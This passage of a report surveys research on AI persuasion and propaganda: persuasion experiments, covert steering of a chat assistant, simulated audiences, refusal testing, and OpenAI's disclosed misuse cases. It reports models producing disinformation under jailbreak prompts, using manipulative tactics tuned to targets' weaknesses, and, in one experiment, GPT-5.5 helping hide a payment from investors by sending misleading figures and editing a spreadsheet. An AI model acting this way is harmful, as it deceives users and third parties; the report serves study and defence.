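The human persuaders were ordinary recruits who wrote about 14 words per question, against Claude's 70, so the experiment compares Claude with motivated amateurs. Claude's advantage over them started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers. People who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments became less willing to follow it afterwards. A campaign that relies on lies may have the same problem if its audience can check some of them. People can often check claims about local events, but rarely claims about secret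 ones.

The earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues found that models were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements, but newer models are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In the first of two studies, conversations with the models raised support for in-state college fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, although the researchers had to estimate the video's effect from an earlier study because of a technical fault.

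Not every comparison favours the models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation between studies to context. Still, models are now more persuasive than advertisements, at least for people who agree to talk to them.

### The dispute over tailoring

Matching a message to its reader's psychology is central to the popular fear of AI propaganda and to the story of Cambridge Analytica. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that such tailoring assumes different people respond differently to the same message. If one argument works best on nearly everybody, an attacker gains little from knowing who is reading.

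Studies differ on how much tailoring increases persuasion. In a 2024 paper by Sandra Matz and colleagues, messages that AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, while the gain in Hackenburg's experiments was only 0.43 points. Akbulut and colleagues, who contrast these results, suggest that part of the gap arises because the papers define personalisation differently.

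Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages tailored to psychological characteristics, such as personality traits. Hackenburg and colleagues instead gave their models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In more elaborate versions, they trained models on this information along with facts such as age and party. No version improved persuasion by more than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test matching messages to personality, so their results don't show that it is useless.

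They also tested it in conversation, where the person's replies give the model information even without a profile. If someone writes that they oppose a tax because their rent has gone up, any competent model will talk about rent. A profile therefore adds less in conversation than it might to an advertisement, which gets no replies. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

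The measured effect of a tailored message can depend on which message it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generic message moves people by 8 points, a message that fits them by 8.4, and one written for a different kind of person by 6. Tailoring then appears to add 0.4 points over the generic message but 2.4 over the mismatched one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in appeals for donations. Wrongly personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one.

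In Salvi and colleagues' best-known result, when GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent in a debate, the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than for a human debater without such information. (If the odds would otherwise be even, this raises the chance from 50% to 64.4%.) *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the result as evidence that personalisation is "a decisive factor". But the comparison both replaces a human with a model and adds personal data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it.

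People may like a message that suits them without changing their minds. Matz and colleagues relied largely on people's own ratings of the messages, and Chen and colleagues point out that such ratings rarely match how much a message changes opinions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they donated.

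Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment included a version of the model without personalisation, which changed stated votes about as much as the personalised one. However, the personalised model made supporters of one candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, more likely to say they would vote, while the version without personalisation did not. Supporters of his opponent showed no such pattern, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

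Tailoring the wording seems to make a strong generic argument slightly more persuasive. A gain of 0.43 points is about 5% of the average effect in Hackenburg's experiments, and an attacker with inaccurate profiles could lose more than that by sending mismatched messages. Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to approach, because some people need convincing and others need only a push to act.

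In a covert experiment in 2024 and 2025, meant to test tailoring outside the laboratory, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on Reddit for about four months. They used r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some of the accounts claimed false identities, including that of a rape survivor. To tailor some comments, a model guessed personal details about the recipient from that person's earlier posts. None of the forum's users had consented. The researchers' draft reported that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, but they decided not to publish it after protests from the moderators and Reddit. Apart from the ethical failure, the invented identities make the result hard to interpret, because readers may have deferred to a supposed survivor's experience rather than to an argument. The forum's users may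 also be easier to persuade than other people, since they ask to have their opinions challenged.

### Facts, techniques and false facts

If facts account for most of a model's persuasiveness, the fear that models will exploit human biases looks partly misplaced. Persuading someone about the minimum wage, for example, would depend more on information about the policy than on information about biases such as loss aversion. AIhub similarly reports that the models persuade through the number of claims they make rather than through skill at psychological manipulation.

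The evidence that using facts makes AI models more persuasive is good but not uniform. When Lin and colleagues told the model in their Canadian experiment to avoid facts, its effect on votes for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, fell from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. But the effect did not fall significantly for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland. Chen, Kalla and Le gave their models the same instruction to use facts that Hackenburg and colleagues had used. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7 and made little difference to the other models in their first study.

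Facts also seem to matter less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, compared with a non-political conversation.

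The second of these studies compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, increasing the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies by 23.7. Several strategies, such as evoking future regret or moving from small commitments to larger ones, are closer to what people fear from AI manipulation, but they were only slightly better than facts at producing action. The largest increases in signing came among people who already supported the cause.

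This suggests that a hostile campaign could mobilise sympathisers more easily than it could convert opponents. But signing a petition takes a minute, and the result is weak evidence of whether a chatbot could get someone to desert or riot.

A more basic objection is that facts can be used to manipulate. David Rand, a senior author of both the Lin and the 2025 Hackenburg papers, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A voter who hears twenty true statements about a policy's costs and none about its benefits learns something but gets a distorted picture. The voter may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, which would be a mental shortcut, so even a list of facts can exploit a bias.

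False claims can also persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. A version without safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued in favour and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards, had similar effects in both directions. Between 23% and 27% of the checkable claims these models made in favour of the theories were clearly false.

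When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims fell to about 6%, and the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points. That increase still matters because about nine in ten of the theories were false. True statements mixed with a few false ones still made people somewhat more confident in something untrue.

Lies seem to have been much more useful here than in Hackenburg's experiments, where telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The subject may explain the difference. Most policies have plenty of true arguments for and against them, so a persuader has little need to invent any, but someone arguing that aircraft trails are a means of mind control has few true arguments to use. Wartime rumours are probably closer to conspiracy theories than to policy debates.

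In Costello's experiments, the model corrected its false claims in a second conversation with participants, and their belief fell below its starting level. But a real propagandist would not send a correction, and the people who most need one may never see it.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In almost all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Over the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only where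 it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. A randomly chosen person from the covert group would lean further towards the assistant's side than someone from the comparison group about 51% of the time, compared with 60% after an open conversation. Opinions on a specific proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after covert argument, which could be due to chance, and by 21 percentage points after the open conversation.

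One reason is that the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen a topic connected with work and money. After five weeks, two thirds of the users in the covert group had never seen it mentioned. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics story to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the covert group still saw no mention of it in the full eight weeks.

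Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people who received the covert arguments moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity does not fully explain the weak effect. The assistant's remarks about basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per covert conversation compared with 212 per open one. A passing comment in an answer about household budgets apparently persuades less than a full argument.

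Users in the covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. More forceful steering would presumably have changed more opinions and driven away more users. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, as the title of another 2026 paper puts it, so suspicion could also weaken the persuasion itself.

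A real attempt might achieve less than this experiment did, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions. A company that trained a model specifically for covert persuasion, or steered its choice of sources, might achieve more.

### From one conversation to an electorate

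These results supply measured numbers for the earlier breakdown of a campaign's effect. Suppose 5 million people will vote on the basic-income proposal. One operator buys advertisements inviting people to an openly persuasive chatbot. Another already controls a general assistant that 2 million of the voters use, and steers it covertly for eight weeks.

If a million voters see the first operator's invitation a month before the vote, about 0.88% of them would have a conversation, based on the rate in Chen and colleagues' advertising test. The shift of 21 percentage points comes from Velez and colleagues, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that about 40% of it would last a month.

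| Step | Invitation to a chatbot | Covert steering |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Voters who have a conversation | 8,800 | Already in the measured effect |
| Shift | 21 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Votes changed at first | About 1,850 | Not measured separately |
| Votes changed on election day | About 740 | About 20,000 |
| Share of the electorate | 0.015% | 0.4% |

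The covert assistant has a much weaker effect on each user but changes about 27 times as many votes as the first operator does. To match it, the first operator would need about 238,000 conversations. At the same response rate, it would have to show the invitation to about 27 million people, more than five times the electorate. Holding the conversations the day before the vote would keep the effect from fading but still change only about 1,850 votes. The full effect of 21 percentage points would hold only if every voter had the conversation just before voting.

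Both columns rest on assumptions that favor the operator. They apply the measured shift to everyone, but participants in the experiment were always given arguments against their existing view, and people who already support the proposal have no vote to change. They also leave out the opposing campaign. The figure of 20,000 votes is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, or from 32,000 votes lost to 74,000 gained.

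Even so, 20,000 votes could decide a close referendum. Few attackers control such a popular assistant, but almost any attacker can buy advertisements. Social media posts don't require anyone to start a conversation, the step at which more than 99% of people drop out, but most people will scroll past them.

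## Tests of what models will plan, write and refuse

An attacker could try out messages on simulated people before sending any to real ones. If a language model predicted people's choices well enough, it could replace the paid participants in a persuasion experiment at very little cost, and no outsider would see the messages that failed. The attacker would also need a model that would write the messages, and developers train their models to refuse some of these requests. Researchers can test whether a model can predict choices and whether it will write the messages by examining only the model. Such tests are cheap and can cover subjects too dangerous to try on people, but they don't measure a campaign's effect.

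### Predicting choices

Centaur is the best-known system for predicting human choices. Its developers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, on 160 psychology experiments that they had transcribed into ordinary language (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026). The experiments include more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, according to Pirolli's *Not Even Wrong* (2025). Dezfouli and colleagues also began by training a network to imitate players of one simple game, but Centaur covers gambling, memory and many other tasks.

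Centaur matches human behaviour better than the original Llama and better than older models that psychologists built for particular tasks. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) adds that this holds for some tasks Centaur was not trained on. Pirolli objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. Without an explanation of that thinking, it is hard to know where Centaur's predictions will fail, though a propagandist may not care as long as they are right.

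*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a task in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. A model built for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur sorted the cards itself, it made far more mistakes than people do, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

Simulating a person is harder than predicting a real person's next choice, because the model has to build on its own earlier predictions, including the wrong ones, instead of on what the person actually did. An attacker with a new message has no record of how anyone responded to it, so they have to rely on simulation.

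### Simulated audiences

General-purpose models can also simulate an audience. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, compared simulated participants with real ones in three foreign-policy experiments, some on individuals and some on groups. The simulations got the direction of the effects right in all three but could get their size wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

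That would help an attacker who has many drafts and can run only one trial. But if all the drafts push people in the intended direction, the attacker needs to compare the sizes of their effects to choose the strongest. A simulated audience may also match the share of people for and against a policy in a survey and still be wrong about how many would change their minds after reading a message. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point in its title.

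Simulations of known biases can exaggerate them greatly. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make choices in conversation with a chatbot. Some choices tested framing and others tested status quo bias, the preference for an option because it is already in place. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, each participant's demographic details and earlier conversation, and asked it to choose as that person would. The table gives the size of each bias as Cohen's h, after a short and easy conversation:

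| Choice | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem (framing) | 0.21 | 1.77 |
| Restaurant distance in miles or minutes (framing) | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Public transport or car (framing) | 0.23 | 2.22 |
| Dividing a budget (status quo) | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Choosing an investment (status quo) | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Accepting a job offer (status quo) | 0.46 | 2.78 |

An h of 0.46 could mean that 61% of one group and 39% of the other choose an option. With an h of 2.78, the split would be about 99% to 1%. A planner who trusted the simulation would expect almost everyone to stay in their current job, when many would leave.

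Part of the reason may be that the researchers set GPT-4.1 to give its single most likely answer every time, which removes much of the variety found among real people. The disease problem and its expected result were presumably also in the model's training data. When told to be highly susceptible to biases, the model showed a bias in 11 of the 12 tests, while real people showed one in only six. GPT-4.1 predicted individual choices correctly between 48% and 76% of the time, depending on the problem, and random guessing would be right about half the time. Leaving out the demographic details hardly changed how well the simulation reproduced people's biases, which is one more reason to doubt the value of crude profiles.

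Newer models are not necessarily better at predicting human biases. With minimal instructions, GPT-4.1 correctly indicated whether people would show a bias in nine of the 12 tests, while the more capable GPT-5 did so in only four. Better reasoning may make it harder for a model to reproduce people's poor reasoning. Earlier research cited in *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated people get more answers right than real people do.

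The most discouraging results for a planner come from tests against real behaviour. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested models against two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. Models not trained on data from the trials misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their estimates of the campaigns' effects varied erratically in size and direction. After training on pilot data, models could predict individual decisions only in Sweden, where a questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccination. An ordinary statistical regression on the same answers was about as useful, so the value came from the questionnaire, which an attacker would have to get a foreign population to fill in.

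For now, simulated audiences seem most useful for discarding weak drafts. An attacker who relied on them to choose the final message, or to decide whether a campaign was worth running, could easily be wrong.

### How developers train refusals

A language model has no built-in rule against writing propaganda. Developers teach it to refuse during post-training, usually by two methods. They train it on example requests together with the replies they want, some of which are refusals. They also have people, or another model that follows written principles, compare pairs of replies, and they use these comparisons to train a separate model that scores replies. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the scoring model's estimate of the chance that a judge prefers A is

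P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

For instance, if a refusal scores 2 and a compliant reply scores 0, the judge should prefer the refusal about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce replies with high scores.

Refusal is a learned tendency, so a model may refuse a request in one form and accept it in another that its training didn't cover. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, found a large gap of this kind. They tested GPT-4o on 100 extremely harmful topics, including mass murder, torture and human trafficking. It refused every request for direct help with the act, but when asked to persuade someone else to commit it, the model tried to do so on 59 of the 100 topics.

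### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

That comparison is part of a larger test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which covers 600 topics in six categories, from harmless opinions to extreme violence. A model receives instructions to persuade a simulated person who strongly disagrees. A second model then classifies each message as an attempt to persuade, a refusal, or neither. The test measures whether models try to persuade, not whether they succeed, because a simulated person's response is a poor guide to how a real person would respond.

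The classifications are fairly reliable. The classifying model agreed with human raters on 84% of a sample of messages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 53% of messages. But the classifier did hardly better than guessing when it rated how forceful an attempt was on a scale with 100 levels.

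The companies appear to have improved their models after learning of the results. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI, the nonprofit research organisation behind the test, reports much lower rates of harmful persuasion from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

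Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the extreme topics when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. The length of reasoning made no difference to the rates for GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since, and Gemini's rates rose and fell so much between versions that the old results are a poor guide to the current one.

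Extreme topics such as torture are also less relevant to psychological warfare, because a campaign to divide a population rarely needs them. It may need only a conspiracy theory or one side of an ordinary political dispute. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to promote conspiracy theories, or to argue for undermining human control of AI, only 15% to 20% of the time, though their predecessors had almost never refused.

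Developers also publish their own tests when they release a model. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to attempt manipulation than earlier models, but found no evidence that its attempts were more likely to succeed. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of changing a participant's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, although there were too few participants to rule out chance. Google's statement is accurate, but a test that small could easily have missed a real increase.

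### Tactics after a model accepts

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuSafety, which tests both whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and which tactics they use when they accept. The researchers gave eight models 472 such tasks, including financial scams, and had each model talk to a simulated target. People checked whether the model had refused. If it hadn't, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the conversation for 15 unethical tactics, scoring each 0 if absent, 1 if unclear and 2 if clearly present.

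Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also one of the eight models tested, refused most of the tasks, more than any other model. In the tasks it accepted, it used more unethical tactics than most of the other models. Liu and colleagues conclude that how often a model refuses harmful tasks does not predict how restrained it is in the tasks it accepts. The comparison is not quite fair, because each model was scored only on the tasks it accepted, and these differed between models. The result still suggests that developers had trained the models more thoroughly to refuse harmful tasks than to avoid unethical tactics.

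PersuSafety also ran a test that comes close to matching a bias to a person. In some conversations, the researchers told the model about the target's weaknesses, such as anxiety or a dislike of conflict. All four models in this test then used more unethical tactics, even when the goal was harmless. With harmless goals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for using guilt rose from 0.70 to 1.28. With unethical goals, GPT-4o made more manipulative emotional appeals to emotionally sensitive targets than to resilient ones (1.80 versus 1.12).

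Models adapt their tactics to a weakness that someone describes to them, but this doesn't show that the adapted messages work better on people, because the targets were simulated and Claude also judged how persuasive the conversations were. Akbulut and colleagues found that manipulative cues were a poor guide to success with real participants. All eight models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### The NATO centre's test

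The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga that NATO accredits but does not run, tested willingness to produce disinformation more directly. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, report what happened when testers sent eight models prompts designed to get around their safeguards. A model's vulnerability score is the percentage of these prompts that produced a reply violating policy:

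| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% | 0.91% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% | 14.77% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% | 7.73% |
| Mistral-Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% | 10.91% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% | 13.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% | 20.91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% | 4.56% |
| Huihui AI | 80% | 74.5% | 10% |

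The Huihui AI model, an open-weight model that had its safety training deliberately removed, has a misinformation score only about six points higher than that of DeepSeek-R1, which still had its safety training. Removing the training seems to matter much more for harmful content, which covers subjects such as weapons and planning crimes. Perhaps developers train harder against those subjects because a request for weapons instructions is easier to recognise than a false claim about the economy. War and conflict was the worst subject for misinformation in every model with a published breakdown, with scores from 8% for Claude to 95% for Huihui AI.

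The scores do not show how often a model misleads an ordinary user. Plain requests for harmful content succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 48% for the most effective adversarial technique. The scores also do not measure uplift, because a false article counts as a success even if it would convince no one or the attacker could have written it unaided. Attackers can choose the most compliant model, so Claude's low score does little to limit them while the models at the bottom of the table remain available.

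*Beyond Spam Bots* also makes a stronger claim, that an automated seven-day campaign of health disinformation reached more than 85,000 people, led 347 users to repeat its claims, and raised searches for an alternative remedy by 35%. But the paper does not explain whether the campaign ran on real platforms or in a simulation, or how it separated the campaign's effect on searches from other causes. Without these details, the figures are much weaker evidence than the vulnerability scores.

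### Small models with political personas

Some propaganda tasks contain little that a model would refuse. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested four small models that could run on ordinary hardware without any developer's involvement. Each was given eight political personas with their own ideology, tone and style of argument. The models wrote 11,520 replies to 180 discussions from the Reddit forum r/changemyview and never refused. The true refusal rate in these conditions is therefore very probably below 3/11,520, or 0.026%.

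This is less alarming than it sounds, because a single sarcastic left-wing reply about taxes is not harmful in itself and looks like something a real user might write. But thousands of such replies from invented people could form a covert influence operation.

The replies kept closely to their personas, with median scores between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and the choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. When a model had to answer a counter-argument, the share of replies from extreme personas that the judge rated as strongly ideological rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. The judge was a small language model from the same family as one of the four models that wrote the replies, and no human checked its ratings.

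Olejnik suggests that this consistency could expose the accounts, since real people change their tone and contradict themselves. A platform could look for accounts whose opinions and style hardly vary across subjects. The idea is plausible but untested, because the study did not include human accounts for comparison. Committed activists can also be very consistent, so a platform using this test could silence them by mistake.

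Olejnik concludes that fully automated influence operations are feasible with equipment available today. The experiment supports this for writing and checking replies, but it didn't test whether anybody would read or believe them.

### What separates acceptable requests from harmful ones

A refusal is only useful if the model can distinguish a propagandist from the many other people who ask about persuasion. The following requests all draw on the same knowledge of human psychology:

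| Request | Target | Concealment | Intent | Scale | Reasonable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain confirmation bias | Nobody | None | Usually to learn | One reader | Answer |
| Draft a health department's letter about vaccination | Adults in one region | None, as the department signs it | To protect the readers | Thousands of people | Help, with accurate claims |
| Write attacks on an agency's press release so its staff can practise replying | The agency that asks | None, as the staff know | Defence | A few employees | Help if the purpose is credible |
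| Write comments about a tax from invented citizens | Voters | False identities | To make support look larger | Hundreds of posts | Decline, but offer one signed article |
| Plan a covert smear of a named politician | One person, and the voters | Hidden organiser | To damage a reputation by deceit | A whole electorate | Refuse |

Scale, a named target and concealment are each not enough to show that a request is harmful. The vaccination letter may reach more people than the comments about the tax, and journalists investigate named politicians all the time. Concealment is a better sign, since people cannot properly judge an argument if somebody has deceived them about who is making it. But a whistleblower may have good reasons to stay anonymous, which is different from posing as a hundred invented people.

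Whether a model should refuse often depends on the requester's intent, which is the fact it is least able to check. The practice attacks on the press release could be word for word the same as real ones, differing only in who asks for them and what happens to them afterwards. The smear is easier to recognise because the request includes its target, concealment and purpose. One company's model refused to help with a plan of this kind against Japan's prime minister.

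### The cost of refusing too much

Developers could reduce misuse by training models to refuse anything that resembles manipulation, but most of the refused requests would be legitimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives a million requests about influencing people and that 1,000 come from propagandists. If it refuses 95% of the propagandists' requests and 5% of the others, it refuses 950 hostile requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, or about 53 mistaken refusals for each correct one.

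A teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda needs realistic examples, because pupils who have seen only a definition of false urgency may not recognise it in an advertisement. Health campaigns have to change what people do, and good ones often use the same research on framing and defaults that people worry others will misuse. Kowal and colleagues mention helping people quit smoking and making them more willing to be vaccinated as beneficial uses of AI persuasion. A model that treated every attempt to change behaviour as an attack on autonomy would be useless for both the lesson and the campaign.

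All the models in the first Attempt to Persuade Eval agreed to argue for harmless facts and opinions, so the more cautious ones were not refusing all persuasion. But harmless subjects, such as whether cake is better than pie, are a weak test for excessive refusal. A better test would include borderline requests from teachers and doctors, which a careless developer might easily train a model to reject.

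Preparing a defence can require asking a model for help that looks highly suspicious. In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025) used three language models to write attacks on 972 press releases from ten American agencies, most of them concerned with defence. Each model applied 23 persuasion techniques to every release, writing both a long statement and a social media post for each technique, which produced 134,136 attacks in total. The aim was to help agencies anticipate hostile arguments. Refusals would have prevented the exercise but hindered attackers less, since two of the three models were open-weight.

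Kao and colleagues withheld the exact prompt because others might misuse it. That is a sensible compromise, though a large collection of finished attacks could also interest an attacker.

### Plans in harmless-looking parts

A model that judges each request separately can refuse a complete plan and still help with most of its parts. A campaign against a politician might involve a summary of public opinion, a translation and an analysis of readers' comments. Honest campaigners also ask for all of these. The harmful purpose lies in how the parts fit together, and perhaps only the user knows that.

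The closest published experiment concerns fraud. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 act as an assistant to the fictional founder of a company that was closing down. The founder had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide the payment from investors. GPT-5.5 sent the investors a misleading figure, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite board minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment.

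Only the founder's last request openly called for a false record of a decision, and by then the model had already done most of what the fraud required. It had also seen files that revealed the problem, including a lawyer's instruction not to send the figure without her approval, so it had more warning than a model would get from a series of unconnected questions. The failure was avoidable, since GPT-5.5 recognised the problem in another run of the same scenario and refused to send the notice.

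The experiment was a simulation, and Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models fail, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. An influence campaign would probably be harder for a model to recognise than this fraud, because the campaign's early steps need not involve anything false. A model could refuse more often as suspicious requests accumulate in one conversation, but not if the user spreads them across several models. A company that monitors accounts can connect requests from different conversations, but only on its own service.

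## Misuse that AI companies have caught

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google monitor how people use their models and publish reports on some of the misuse they find. These reports are the best public evidence of what propagandists ask models to do, although the companies choose which cases to describe. In the clearest case, ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against a Japanese politician, and the campaign went ahead without it.

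### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's first female prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

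The user wanted to spread attacks on Takaichi under false identities and to stir up existing discontent over issues such as the cost of living. ChatGPT refused to help. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six themes in the original request, so the operators had apparently carried out most of the plan without ChatGPT.

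OpenAI's investigators then searched for the campaign online and found a small number of posts from late October onward on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. The posts used a hashtag accusing Takaichi of far-right ties, which had appeared in the status report. A month after the operators opened a YouTube channel, none of its videos about Takaichi had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and posts on X typically got no reaction. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days, so the investigators probably missed some of the activity.

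The refusal did not stop the campaign, and nobody can tell how much it weakened the operation. Better planning would not have saved the accounts or given them followers. ChatGPT might have improved the Japanese, since the first version of the hashtag was unidiomatic and a more natural one replaced it in November. A Pixiv account that used the hashtag labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators also had other AI tools. OpenAI found no sign that its own models had produced any of the campaign's posts.

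The user mostly asked for help editing reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. These reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, 300 operators in one province and thousands of fake accounts. They also described experiments with locally run open-weight models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm the use of these models or the number of staff, but it matched some other claims to material online. For example, the user described a false rumour that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a rumour in 2023.

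Judging by the user's own figures, most of the work probably reached very few people. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. At 44 cents a post, Musser's average for Russian operations, writing 50,000 posts by hand would cost about $22,000. A model that cut this by 70% would save about $15,000, which is very little for an organisation with hundreds of staff.

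The operations against dissidents may have done more harm. The user described attacks on dissidents' mental health, pressure on their families, and officers who posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a critic. In some of the status reports, operators claimed that dissidents had become less active or given up. Operators have an incentive to exaggerate, but these claims are easier to believe than one about changing Japanese public opinion, because the Chinese police can also arrest people and question their relatives. Much of this is coercion, which doesn't depend on exploiting a cognitive bias.

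As far as OpenAI could see, ChatGPT helped the secret programme only by improving the writing in its paperwork. The user revealed the programme's tactics, targets and staffing to an American company in the process, so using a monitored model may well have done the user more harm than good.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic rate most of the influence operations they find on the Breakout Scale, which comes from the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. It has six categories, which the two companies apply roughly as follows:

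- **One:** the content stays in one community on one platform.
- **Two:** it appears on several platforms but does not reach real communities beyond the operation's own accounts.
- **Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Four:** mainstream media carry it.
- **Five and Six:** it attracts broad public attention or affects policy.

The scale describes how far content spreads, not how many people read or believe it. One operation in OpenAI's February report defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts got fewer than ten reactions each. OpenAI still put it at the low end of Category Four because some Argentine news sites published its articles. The Russian network Rybar has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, but OpenAI rated it lower,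 at the high end of Category Three, because it did not see mainstream outlets repeating Rybar's content.

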